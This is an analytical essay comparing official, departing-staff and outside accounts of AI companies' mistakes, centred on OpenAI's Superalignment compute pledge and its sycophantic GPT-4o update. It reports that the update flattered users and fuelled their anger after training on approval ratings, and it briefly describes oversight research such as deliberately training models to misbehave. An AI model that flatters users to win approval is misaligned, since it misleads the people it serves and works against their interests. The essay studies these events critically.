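# How AI organisations, their departing staff and outside critics explain the same strategic mistakes

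## Who tells the story when an AI organisation makes a mistake?

Organisations that build advanced AI or work to make it safe sometimes make decisions that they or others later call mistakes, such as failing to provide promised resources, releasing a product too early or breaking up a team. The organisation and departing staff may each publish an account, and reporters, critics, investigators and courts add their own. These accounts often agree on what happened but differ on why. A reader who sees only one will probably miss facts that its author had reason to leave out.

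Most of the well-documented cases concern two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a non-profit, and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation still controls its commercial business. The Foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that the company would not sell shares to the public that year because it wanted to put safety first, as Revell reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (2026). A group of senior researchers left OpenAI over its approach to safety and founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, between December 2020 and February 2021, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026). Anthropic describes its purpose as securing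 the benefits of AI and mitigating its risks. It became a listed company on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls the largest initial public offering in history.

Non-profit safety organisations are much smaller than AI companies. METR tests what AI models can do, and Redwood Research studies how to keep control of models that may be untrustworthy. Groups like these are funded largely by grants and donations, so the readers they most need to satisfy are funders and fellow researchers, whereas a company has to consider customers, investors and regulators.

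### Three kinds of account

An official retrospective is an organisation's own published account of something it did and what it got wrong. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), for instance, OpenAI explained how it came to release a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and fuelled their anger, and conceded that the release "was the wrong call".

A departure account is a public statement, essay, interview or testimony about an organisation by someone who has left it. For example, when Jan Leike resigned in May 2024 as OpenAI's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024).

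Third-party accounts come from reporters, critics, investigators and courts outside the organisation. For example, OpenAI's Superalignment team, which Leike had helped to lead, was meant to work out how to control AI smarter than people. One critic, writing in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, concluded from the team's breakup that the company no longer took catastrophic risk seriously.

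Accounts from organisations, departing staff and outside critics can overlap. The Lawfare article bases its conclusion partly on Leike's posts, so it does not independently confirm complaints that appear in both. A newspaper story full of quotations from former staff is still a third-party account, because the reporter chose the quotations and decided what to put around them. A source's position can also change. Leike later joined Anthropic, so anything he has written about OpenAI since then comes from a competitor's employee as well as a former insider.

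### Why a strategic mistake is hard to establish

A strategic mistake is a bad choice about direction, priorities, resources or commitments, while a technical fault is a defect in a system. The flattering model of April 2025 involved a clear technical fault and a debatable choice, and the quality of the evidence for each differs greatly.

The fault arose in training. OpenAI refines its models partly by reinforcement learning: the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. For the April update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. The company finished releasing the update on a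 Friday. By Sunday its staff could see something was wrong, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so even the technical cause is not fully settled, but the fault itself is clear because the company could compare the new model's behaviour with the old one's.

The decision to release the update is harder to judge. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had gone well, but some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test and trial results, and within about a week of the release it called that choice wrong. That admission makes this an unusually easy case, but an older choice lay behind the decision. OpenAI says that staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time and that researchers were working on related problems, yet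 the release process contained no test for it. Whether that was a mistake of priorities depends on what the same people would otherwise have left undone, which OpenAI doesn't say in its post.

Most strategic decisions cannot be undone by restoring an earlier version. *Pathways to AGI* credits Anthropic with a serious programme of safety research, but also holds that the company's success sped up the commercial race its founders had partly hoped to slow. Judging whether the founding was a mistake requires a comparison with a world in which those researchers stayed at OpenAI, which nobody can observe. Some narrower questions can be answered. For example, company records could show whether the Superalignment team received the 20 percent of computing resources that OpenAI pledged to it, but not whether the full amount would have made later models safer.

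People also disagree about the goal. In *Revisiting the study of policy failures*, Bovens and 't Hart (2016) looked back over twenty years of their own research on governments and argued that "success" and "failure" are labels that interested parties and observers attach to a policy. Few policies go entirely to plan, and there is "no self-evident yardstick" for how far one must fall short to count as a failure. They distinguish a policy's measured performance from its reputation and show that the two can differ widely. During the global financial crisis, the Australian government subsidised home insulation as part of an A$42 billion package, and Australia avoided a recession. Four young workers died during some 200,000 installations. That was a better safety record than the industry's average, but all four deaths fell within a few weeks, the press and the opposition seized on them, and the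 government closed the programme and removed the minister. Some analysts later blamed avoidable design errors, while others thought more skilful public relations might have saved the programme.

Hudson's *Policy failure* quotes a working definition from the political scientist Allan McConnell: a policy fails if it does not fundamentally achieve what its proponents set out to achieve, and if opposition to it is great or support almost absent. Applying this definition requires settling what the proponents set out to achieve, which is difficult with AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a legal form for companies that pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. A decision to move researchers from safety work to a product might serve shareholders but harm the public. Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) cites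 experts who say that Anthropic's structure leaves it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. That leeway also gives a company considerable influence over what counts as failure.

Bovens and 't Hart name cases, including the invasion of Iraq, that few observers hesitate to call failures, so failure is not merely a matter of opinion. Usually, though, a verdict of "strategic mistake" combines checkable facts with a guess about how the alternative would have turned out and a view about what the organisation was for. Two honest authors can therefore agree on the facts and still reach opposite verdicts.

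### Four things an author can do with an awkward fact

Suppose a company promised one of its teams a fifth of its computing power and delivered much less. A spokesman writing about the team can deny it and say the team got everything it was promised. He can leave it out and publish a warm farewell that never mentions computing power. He can describe it vaguely, saying the company "could have supported the team better". Or he can admit it and explain it favourably, perhaps by saying that user demand grew so fast that the company needed every chip to keep its service running.

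The sociologist Stanley Cohen, who studied how people avoid knowing about atrocities, drew a related distinction between literal denial, in which a person rejects the facts, and interpretive denial, in which the person accepts them but gives them a different meaning. RealKM's *Ways of not knowing* (2016) summarises his work. Admitting a mistake but giving it a favourable cause resembles a mild form of interpretive denial, except that the cause may be true. Silence and vagueness need their own categories because they require no false statement. A company worried about leaks and lawsuits has good reason to prefer them to a flat denial, which a single email can refute.

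Within days, OpenAI moved from a vague account of its flattering model to an admission. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote, "We fell short and are working on getting it right." Willison (2025), an independent software developer, criticised that post as "relatively thin". He was delighted with the longer one that followed, and compared it to a good postmortem, the report that engineers write after a service breaks down. In the longer post, OpenAI explained that it decided to launch "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". This explanation favours OpenAI because it attributes the mistake to listening to users, but it may well be right. OpenAI also disclosed the testers' doubts, which it could have kept to itself and which make the decision look worse, and that is some reason to believe the rest.

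The grammar of a sentence can obscure who is responsible for a problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI companies closely, complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the prospectus Anthropic filed before its share sale mentions existential risk (the possibility that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future) only briefly and in the passive voice. Such sentences can present a danger without saying who creates it. Mowshowitz is a critic who wants companies to speak much more bluntly about this danger, and a prospectus is not a retrospective. But a company can also describe its past mistakes this way, for example by writing of "gaps in the process" without saying who left them.

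Silence is the hardest of the four to detect. Readers can check a denial, and a vague phrase can prompt them to ask what it refers to, but an account that omits something can read as smoothly as a complete one. Readers usually notice the omission only when an author in another position mentions what was left out.

### When an omission is systematic

A single omission proves little, because the author may not have known the fact, may have been short of space or under legal advice in that one case, or may have been careless. An omission is systematic when it recurs across authors in the same position, and the missing fact is one that people in that position would normally know and that bears on why things went wrong. If several organisations writing about unrelated events all fail to name the person who took the decision, their shared position is the most likely cause, since no one author's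 character or circumstances can explain the pattern. If only one organisation does this, the habit is its own.

Research on government offers some reason to expect such patterns. McConnell (2010), in *Policy Success, Policy Failure and Grey Areas In-Between*, observes that a policy's supporters are keen to claim success, that its opponents are more likely to call it a failure, and that the truth often lies somewhere between. *Whose Success Counts* (2026) describes how different groups judged Australia's carbon-pricing scheme. Energy-intensive firms judged it by competitiveness and the cost of adjusting. Households judged it by fairness and by electricity bills, which rose eight to twelve percent in 2012–13, and the opposition parties treated it as an election issue. Their standards never converged, and a later government repealed the scheme. People who apply different standards will presumably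 also differ about which facts are worth mentioning. This is an inference, since both works studied verdicts on public policy and did not count what company statements or resignation letters leave out.

The comparison also has a selection problem, because it leaves out any organisation that never publishes anything about a mistake. The retrospectives that exist may well come from the more candid organisations or concern the less damaging events. There are also so few accounts from any one position that a few counter-examples can overturn an apparent pattern.

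### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Authors in every position write after the event, and this exposes all of them to two errors of judgement.

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to think it was more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) give the example of a voter who in August 2008 rates Barack Obama's chance of winning the presidency at 60 percent and, after he wins, recalls that estimate as 80 percent or more. Using later knowledge to make better plans is ordinary learning, but it is a mistake to judge past decision-makers as if they had that knowledge.

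Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decision-maker knew at the time. For *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey asked students to rate a surgeon's decision to go ahead with an operation that kills 8 percent of patients. The students rated the same decision higher when the patient lived than when he died. Outcome bias distorts the verdict even when everybody knows the odds, unlike hindsight bias, which distorts people's estimate of those odds.

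Judging a decision by its result is sometimes justified. Baron and Hershey point out that when an outsider cannot tell what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is reasonable evidence of a bad decision, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead. Readers are often in this situation with AI companies, which keep most of their internal evidence private.

Hindsight bias takes several forms, which affect some accounts more than others. One is misremembering, which Roese and Vohs sum up as "I said it would happen". A former employee who recalls warning against a decision may be right, or may have had only a doubt at the time and later come to remember it as a warning. Another form is the belief that the result was inevitable. This belief grows stronger the better the story, which is a reason to be wary of well-made magazine articles about a company's failure. Psychologists detect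 misremembering by comparing what people recall with an answer they recorded beforehand. Readers can make the same comparison when an email, memo or announcement from the time survives.

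## What happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team, and where do the accounts disagree?

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team and gave it a four-year deadline. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, would lead it with Leike. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they warned that AI systems much smarter than people could lead to human extinction and might arrive within the decade. By the end of May 2024 both had left and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

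The accounts agree on those events but disagree about how much compute (computing power, mostly from specialised chips) the team received, when its troubles began, what OpenAI had promised it, and whether breaking it up was reasonable.

### The plan and the pledge

OpenAI trained its chatbots largely by having people judge their answers. Leike and Sutskever expected this to stop working once AI systems did things people could no longer follow. They proposed building an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human expert, then running it on a vast scale to work out how to align more capable systems.

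The difficulty was knowing whether to trust such a system. The team planned to use other AI models to help people check the system's work, and to search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of it inside the model. It also planned to deliberately train some models to misbehave, to see whether its tests caught them.

Most of this depended on chips. In a podcast interview that month, Leike said the aim was to "turn compute into alignment" (Filan, 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*). A shortage of chips would therefore hurt this team more than a group that mainly produced theory.

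OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike told Filan that "secured" covered everything OpenAI could already use plus everything it had ordered. He said the company wanted a number large enough to show it was serious, but not so large that people might doubt it would keep the promise, since it also needed chips to train new models. He thought it plausible that the pledge exceeded all other investment in alignment combined. He also said the team might need much less than 20 percent, or a lot more, and still had to work out how to use that much compute wisely. The team had about 20 people and might reach 30 by the end of the year.

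That year Leike told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that "OpenAI is really backing us." He had an obvious reason to be upbeat, because the interview was also a recruitment pitch. But he spoke before anything had visibly gone wrong, so his remark is a useful check on what people remembered later.

### From the board crisis to the break-up

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and gave Altman the news. After OpenAI's staff rebelled, Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the firing. Altman returned, and Sutskever and several other members left the board. Most of what is publicly known about how these events affected Sutskever's Superalignment team comes from a Fortune article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024).

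Sutskever stayed on OpenAI's payroll for another six months but never went back to work there. According to some reports, he still helped lead the Superalignment team remotely, but Kahn's sources said that after Thanksgiving Sutskever neither directed the team's work nor had access to it. If they are right, the team lost one of its two leaders less than five months after OpenAI announced the team. It still produced research, including a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one.

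The team's two leaders, Sutskever and Leike, left in the same week and gave the public opposite impressions of OpenAI. Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024 and wrote that he was "confident" the company would build safe and beneficial AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person). Leike explained his own departure on Friday 17 May, writing that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for some time, until they reached a breaking point (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

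According to Kahn, OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. But Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024) reports that OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research to help the company reach its safety goals.

OpenAI also said this change had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). That seems to conflict with Kahn's order of events. If the reorganisation came first, it was a deliberate decision about structure and may have helped drive Leike out. If it came after the resignations, OpenAI may simply have been deciding what to do with a team that had lost both its leaders. Managers could also have started moving people in April and told the whole team in May, which would make both versions true. Leike's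 posts don't mention a reorganisation.

### Leike's statement and the leaders' reply

The best-known line in Leike's thread is about safety taking a back seat to "shiny products", but he complained about much more than his own team. He wanted OpenAI to put far more of its effort into preparing for its next generations of models, and he listed security, monitoring and the effects of AI on society among the neglected subjects. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* reproduces most of the passage. He was fairly restrained about compute, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and had sometimes struggled to get the compute it needed.

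He did not mention the 20 percent pledge, or say how much compute the team had received or who had refused it more. His account is therefore evidence of a shortage, but does not directly show that OpenAI broke its pledge.

He dated the compute trouble to the past few months but the neglect of safety to "the past years", which include the summer when he told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI was backing his team. He may have kept his doubts to himself while he was hiring, or hindsight bias may have led him to reinterpret earlier events after the relationship broke down. His account of the past few months has better support, because other people described the same trouble.

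Altman answered first with a short post agreeing that "we have a lot more to do". On the Saturday, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, posted a longer reply signed by both men. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* contains the full text. They thanked Leike and listed things OpenAI had done, such as calling for international governance of AGI, releasing GPT-4 safely and adopting a framework for assessing dangerous capabilities. They expected the future to be "harder than the past". They didn't yet know when their models would meet the company's safety bar for release, and accepted that this might delay releases.

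Altman and Brockman did not mention compute, the pledge, the Superalignment team or its four-year goal. Leike had raised compute in public only a day earlier, and they were the two executives best placed to find out what his team had been given. They may have had innocent reasons for saying nothing, such as legal caution or a wish not to quarrel with a respected colleague. But if OpenAI had delivered the compute, they could have answered Leike's most checkable complaint in one sentence, so their silence is modest evidence that it had not.

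Neowin called the reply "a bit long-winded and vague", and The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* said much the same. Kahn read it as a shift from theories about controlling future models to testing the ones OpenAI was then developing. The text only partly supports his reading. Altman and Brockman did stress "empirical understanding", but they also promised research on "different timescales" and described using AI to help people supervise AI, one of the team's main topics, as a hard problem that still needed solving.

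This exchange reflected an older disagreement about what safety work is. According to Axios, Altman had come to believe that the best way to a safe future was to get AI to many people quickly, so that they could get used to it and expose its flaws. On that view, releasing products makes AI safer, and Leike's contrast between safety and products is misleading. The Superalignment plan started from the worry that current methods would fail on systems too clever for people to supervise. Which approach is wiser depends mainly on whether the dangerous flaws of later systems will show up first in weaker ones, while there is still time to fix them. Someone who expects this can reasonably spend most of the chips on the next product, though that will seem reckless to anyone who doubts it.

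### What Fortune's sources said about compute

Four days after Leike's thread, Kahn published accounts from about half a dozen people who knew how the team had operated. All of them said the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

Kahn's sources also said that OpenAI allocated its chips through a budget that it reassessed every quarter, and that the team's regular share was far below a fifth. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute, but the sources said that senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions, according to the sources. One source said that the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. McGrew,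 Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

All six sources spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or for vested equity (shares they had already earned), which OpenAI's exit contracts then allowed it to take back from critics. Kahn calls them "familiar with" the team, so it is unclear how many had worked on it. Colleagues in a group of 25 talk to one another and could easily have shared a grievance and a version of events, so the six are probably weaker evidence than six independent witnesses would be. Their account is credible because they gave details that OpenAI could have quickly contradicted if they had been wrong. They named the executives and described a procedure that must have left records.

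Five of Kahn's six sources said that the compute problems got worse after the board crisis, which fits Leike's "past few months". The sixth disagreed and said that the problems had plagued the group from the beginning.

Both versions can be true, since the team could have been short of chips from the start and then received even fewer, but they suggest different mistakes. If the serious trouble began in November, the most likely cause is the loss of Sutskever, whom the sources described as the only person on the team with enough political capital to get compute for it. OpenAI's mistake would then have been to let a public commitment depend on one person's influence. If the trouble began in July, OpenAI made a public promise and did not budget for it, even while Sutskever, its chief scientist, was helping to lead the team. That would reflect worse on the company, because it could not blame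 the November crisis.

Another detail in Kahn's article gives the lone source some support. One person told him that there had never been clear metrics for calculating the 20 percent, and that nobody had told the team how the total would be spread over the four years. It is hard to budget for an undefined amount, which suggests that the problem existed from the first quarter, even if the events of November added to it.

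A specific figure appeared only later. Tech Brew's 2026 summary of a New Yorker investigation puts the team's share of OpenAI's computing power at around 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware. Tech Brew did no reporting of its own on this point, so its summary does not independently confirm the number.

### Did OpenAI break the pledge?

The answer depends on what 20 percent meant. If OpenAI promised a total of 20 percent of the computing it could do in one year with the compute it had secured by July 2023, then spreading that evenly over four years would take 5 percent of that capacity each year.

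Meanwhile the company was acquiring more chips. Suppose, for illustration, that its total compute was C in the first year and doubled every year after that. The same 5 percent of C would then be 5 percent of the total in the first year, 2.5 percent in the second, 1.25 percent in the third and about 0.6 percent in the fourth. Faster growth would shrink the later shares further.

Kahn's source said OpenAI might instead have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, or perhaps 1 or 2 percent in each of the first three years and the bulk in the fourth. Many people also thought the company was promising a fifth of all its compute, however much it acquired. These readings give very different results under the doubling assumption. The yearly columns show the share of OpenAI's total compute that the work would receive that year.

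| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Sum over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of C in total, spread evenly | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.6% | 0.2C |
| 20% of C in total, mostly at the end (2% of C in each of three years, then 14%) | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 1.75% | 0.2C |
| 20% of C every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 0.8C |
| 20% of OpenAI's current total every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 3C |

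The most generous reading gives the team fifteen times as much compute as the least generous ones, but OpenAI's words "secured to date" rule it out. Leike's explanation to Filan seems to me to favour 20 percent of C every year. He was talking about hardware that OpenAI had or had ordered, and a project that is given a fifth of a company's chips for four years gets a fifth of their output in each of those years. The 5 percent a year reading treats compute as a fixed stock that gets used up, which the announcement does not rule out.

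The team lasted a little over ten months, so only the first year's figures matter for what it should have received. If OpenAI owed the team 20 percent of C every year, the accounts of all of Kahn's sources indicate that it was far behind when it disbanded the team. If it owed an even 5 percent a year, those accounts don't show whether it was behind, because a team that was exactly on schedule would also have received nowhere near 20 percent. Tech Brew's figure of 1 to 2 percent of total compute indicates that OpenAI was behind on this reading too. Even if its total compute had already doubled, that share would be only 2 to 4 percent of C. But if OpenAI meant to deliver most of the compute in the final year, 1 or 2 percent was on schedule, and nobody can call the pledge broken until July 2027.

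Kahn's sources compared the team's allocation with the computing power OpenAI had secured as of July 2023, not the larger amount it had by May 2024. The growth in the company's computing power therefore can't explain the shortfall they described, though the schedule for the team's allocation still could.

The refusals are the strongest evidence against the explanation that OpenAI had scheduled the compute for later. Leike had said that the team needed time to learn how to spend so much compute, which would explain why it asked for little at first, but not why managers turned it down when it asked for more. Leike had also told Filan that the pledge assured the team that "there will be compute to do this". OpenAI can argue that it did not break the pledge's literal wording, but if Kahn's sources are right, that assurance had failed within a year.

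### Whom was the compute for?

OpenAI later offered a different defence, that it had not promised the compute to the team. In the summer of 2024 five senators asked Altman, in a letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024), whether the company would honour its commitment to devote 20 percent of its computing resources "to research on AI safety". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it would continue to uphold the promise, which he said covered safety-related research over multiple years, as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. He added that OpenAI had always intended the commitment for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. On 1 August Altman posted that "at least 20%" would go to safety efforts "across the entire company", in a message reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

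OpenAI was partly right to distinguish the Superalignment team from the wider alignment effort. In its 2023 announcement, it dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and called the new team its "chief basic research bet", but it also expected many other teams to contribute. Leike took some care over the same distinction when he told Filan what the compute was for, correcting "this effort" to "the effort of aligning superintelligence".

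The wider claim, that the pledge covered safety in general, is much harder to defend. The announcement described the team's work as additional to existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. Leike estimated that more than a hundred people, and perhaps hundreds, were already working on aligning current models, which had once been his own department's job. If OpenAI can count the chips these people use towards the pledge, it may be able to meet it without giving anything extra to the problem it was meant to address.

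The senators had made this easier by asking about "AI safety" instead of superintelligence. They had also left out the words "secured to date", as did the headline on Kahn's article. Outsiders thus tended to overstate the promise, while OpenAI made it vaguer. Altman's post also omitted "secured to date", so if he meant it literally, he was promising a good deal more compute than the company had offered in 2023, though for a much looser purpose.

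### Was it sensible to fold the team into wider research?

There are better arguments for the decision than the leaders' reply suggests. Several AI safety experts told The Information that separating the team from OpenAI's other researchers might have been a mistake all along, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Their view carries some weight because the newsletter presents them as people elsewhere in the industry, not as OpenAI's defenders. Axios noted that Google and Meta had also spread their safety staff across other teams, arguing that safety work should not be confined to a separate team.

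Leike had told Filan that one reason for doing this research inside OpenAI was that he could work closely with the people building the models. If his team's methods were any good, he said, they ought to help align GPT-5, which would test whether the research was useful. A team that the rest of the company sees as slowing its work will probably struggle to get its methods tried.

Critics answered that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a role in decisions. The Superalignment team fits this argument poorly, because it had the chief scientist as one of its leaders and a public pledge behind it, yet by most accounts it was still short of resources. Researchers inside a larger department might have found it easier to get chips, since the department's head would have asked on their behalf.

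OpenAI had tried something similar before. Until ChatGPT launched, the company's alignment team had two halves, one working on current models and the other on problems expected in later ones. The work on current models moved to other teams. OpenAI needed it to turn ChatGPT into a good product, so it grew into the large project that Leike described. The other half became the Superalignment team, which he said was doing research on "a problem that we don't have yet". No product depended on that research in 2024, and a manager with a launch to meet would have had little reason to protect it. The precedent therefore supports merging safety work that a product needs, but gives much less support for merging research like the Superalignment team's.

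Another concern was that the new structure, according to The Information, appeared to put more power within the company directly under Altman. A new Safety and Security Committee, announced later that month to advise the board, consisted of Altman and three other members of that eight-person board. If the underlying problem was that executives kept refusing a safety team's requests, having the team report to the same executives would not have solved it.

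The Decoder also raised the possibility that OpenAI had overestimated the risk from AGI. If so, closing the team could have been right even if OpenAI had treated it badly. But Altman and Brockman did not argue this, and wrote instead that safety work would have to keep up with rising stakes. It is hard to see why a company that had privately stopped worrying would publicly commit itself to that, unless it feared the reaction to admitting it.

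The merger's success depended partly on whether the researchers stayed. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted its leaders to handle AGI responsibly, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff working on long-term safety had gone. The magazine listed eight of them besides Sutskever and Leike, including John Schulman, a co-founder, and Collin Burns, who had led the Superalignment team's research on how models generalise from easy tasks to hard ones. Kokotajlo was not a neutral source, and some of these people may have had better offers or might have left with Leike whatever happened to the team. Even so, their departures limited how far OpenAI could integrate the group into its research, as it had said it would. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company merged safety into research again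 in July 2026, as its head of safety left, so the 2024 merger had evidently not settled how OpenAI would organise its safety work.

The idea of a merger seems defensible, but the way OpenAI carried it out seems much less so. The better test would be whether the former members got more compute for the same research afterwards, but OpenAI's leaders gave no figures in May 2024 that would show this. They also did not explain what would happen to the four-year goal. In 2023 Leike had told Filan that if the team missed that goal, "we have to tell the public". The deadline was still three years away when the team closed, and OpenAI's leaders never had to say whether they had abandoned the goal or given it to someone else.

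### The disputed claims and the records that could settle them

OpenAI's internal records could probably settle most of the open questions. In the table, "silent" means that a person or company commented on these events, or had the chance to, but did not address the claim.

| Claim | Who asserts it | Who denies it | Who is silent | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, not for safety in general | OpenAI in 2023; Leike, speaking to Filan | Kwon and Altman in 2024, who described it as covering safety work across the company | Leike in his resignation posts; Altman and Brockman in their reply | Internal emails and budget papers from mid-2023 that define the pledge |
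| The team received far less than 20% of the compute secured by July 2023 | All of Kahn's sources; Tech Brew, second-hand, with a figure of 1 to 2% | Nobody publicly in these accounts | OpenAI; Leike, who mentioned a shortage but gave no figure | Quarterly compute budgets, set against chips held and ordered in July 2023 |
| Managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra compute | Kahn's sources | Nobody publicly in these accounts | OpenAI, McGrew and Murati | The log of "flex" requests, with the reasons for each decision |
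| The shortage became worse after the board crisis | Five of Kahn's sources; Leike's "past few months" fits | One source, who said that the problems were there from the start | Altman and Brockman | Allocations to the team before and after November 2023 |
| OpenAI put products ahead of safety | Leike | Altman and Brockman, indirectly, by saying that they would accept delays to releases | Sutskever, who expressed confidence in the company | Records of launch decisions, and of how OpenAI divided staff and chips; people would still disagree about the right balance |
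| The merger began weeks before OpenAI confirmed it | OpenAI, as quoted by Axios | Nobody directly, though Kahn puts the disbanding after the resignations | Leike | The first dated instruction to move staff |
| The team's research continued after the merger | OpenAI, which said that it was spreading the work across its research teams | Nobody directly; Kokotajlo's count of departures in Fortune casts doubt on it | Altman and Brockman, who promised safety research without mentioning the team | Project lists, staffing and compute for the same research after May 2024 |

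## What do official retrospectives admit, and what do they leave out?

Since the 1970s, researchers have studied how companies explain their own results, mostly by reading the letters to shareholders in annual reports, where company leaders describe how the year went. Companies normally write these letters after bad years as well as good ones, so the letters largely avoid the selection problem that affects retrospectives and give a better idea of how companies usually explain themselves.

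### How companies explain good and bad years

*Attributions in the Board Room* (Bettman and Weitz, 1983) analysed 181 letters from American companies in metal mining, aerospace, scientific instruments and telecommunications, comparing 1972, a good year for the economy, with 1974, a bad one. According to Hooghiemstra (2003), it classified each cause that managers gave for a result as internal or external to the company, lasting or temporary, and controllable or uncontrollable by managers. For example, a brief fall in the price of copper would be an external, temporary and uncontrollable cause of a mining company's loss. Managers tended to attribute bad results to causes of this kind, and good results to internal, lasting causes that they controlled. *Determinants and consequences of attribution statements on corporate financial performance outcomes* (Meier, 2012) reports that this tendency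 was stronger in the bad year.

*The justification of organizational performance* (Staw, MacKechnie and Puffer, 1983) compared companies that did very well in 1977 with companies that did very badly. Meier counts 49 and 32 respectively, though Hooghiemstra gives a total of 87. Managers in both groups credited good results to the company and blamed bad ones on the industry or the wider environment. They also tended to put bad news early in the report and move quickly to better news. The more credit they took, the more the share price rose in the following month. This does not show that the letters moved the price, but it would encourage managers to keep writing them that way.

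The reviews give no percentages for either study, but a later study suggests how large the effect can be. *The Justification of Organizational Performance in Annual Report Narratives* (Tessarolo, Pagliarussi and da Luz, 2010) examined 49 Brazilian companies and, according to Meier, found that managers attributed 90 percent of good performance to internal causes and 83 percent of bad performance to external ones.

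The obvious explanation, which researchers call motivational, is that managers want to look good. The alternative, which they call informational, is that managers plan for success and know what they did to achieve it, so they naturally credit their own actions when results match the plan. When results fall short, they look for whatever upset the plan, and often find it outside the company. This doesn't require anyone to be defensive, so an honest manager could write much the same letter as a vain one.

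Bettman and Weitz tried to separate the two accounts by comparing good and bad years. The economy is a more plausible cause of a company's losses in a recession than in a boom, so honest managers should blame it more often. According to Tessarolo and colleagues, explanations of bad results fitted this informational account, but explanations of good results fitted the motivational one better. Tsang (2002), in *Self‐Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports*, repeated the study with 208 reports from Singapore and found strong support for the informational account. Gong, Hao and Wang, in *Are performance explanations credible or strategic?*, later used a statistical model to divide managers' external explanations into a credible part and a strategic part, and found that both were associated with worse performance. So some of the blame managers put on outside events is probably deserved.

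The pattern also has exceptions. Meier's study of 142 British companies found that they preferred internal explanations whether their results had improved or worsened. Hooghiemstra describes a study by Salancik and Meindl of 18 American companies over 18 years, in which managers of companies with unstable results did not show the usual bias towards blaming outside events for bad results. Salancik and Meindl thought these managers accepted blame to seem in control. Accepting blame can thus serve a company's interests too, which makes OpenAI's best-known admission harder to interpret.

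### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In its longer post on the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI attributed the problem almost entirely to causes inside the company. Bettman and Weitz would class these causes as internal, temporary and controllable, since OpenAI could add the missing test and change its launch procedure. Most managers in 1974 explained bad results in the opposite way, but OpenAI's explanation fits Salancik and Meindl's idea, because a company that blames itself for a fixable gap also reassures customers that it can prevent a repeat. The explanation may be both sincere and useful to OpenAI.

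OpenAI's most informative admission is that only its safety evaluations could block a launch. These focused on harm by malicious users, with some testing of answers on subjects like suicide and health. No launch test measured flattery, even though it was contrary to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Staff who disliked the model's behaviour therefore had to persuade the company to delay a launch despite favourable metrics. OpenAI promised to let concerns about behaviour block future launches even when the metrics are good, and outsiders can hold it to that promise.

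The favourable results of the user trial were weaker evidence than they seemed, because one of its measures was the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down rating that OpenAI had added to the training. A model trained to win approval would be expected to score well on approval, whether or not its answers were good for people. OpenAI conceded that the trial lacked the right signals, but did not point out this overlap.

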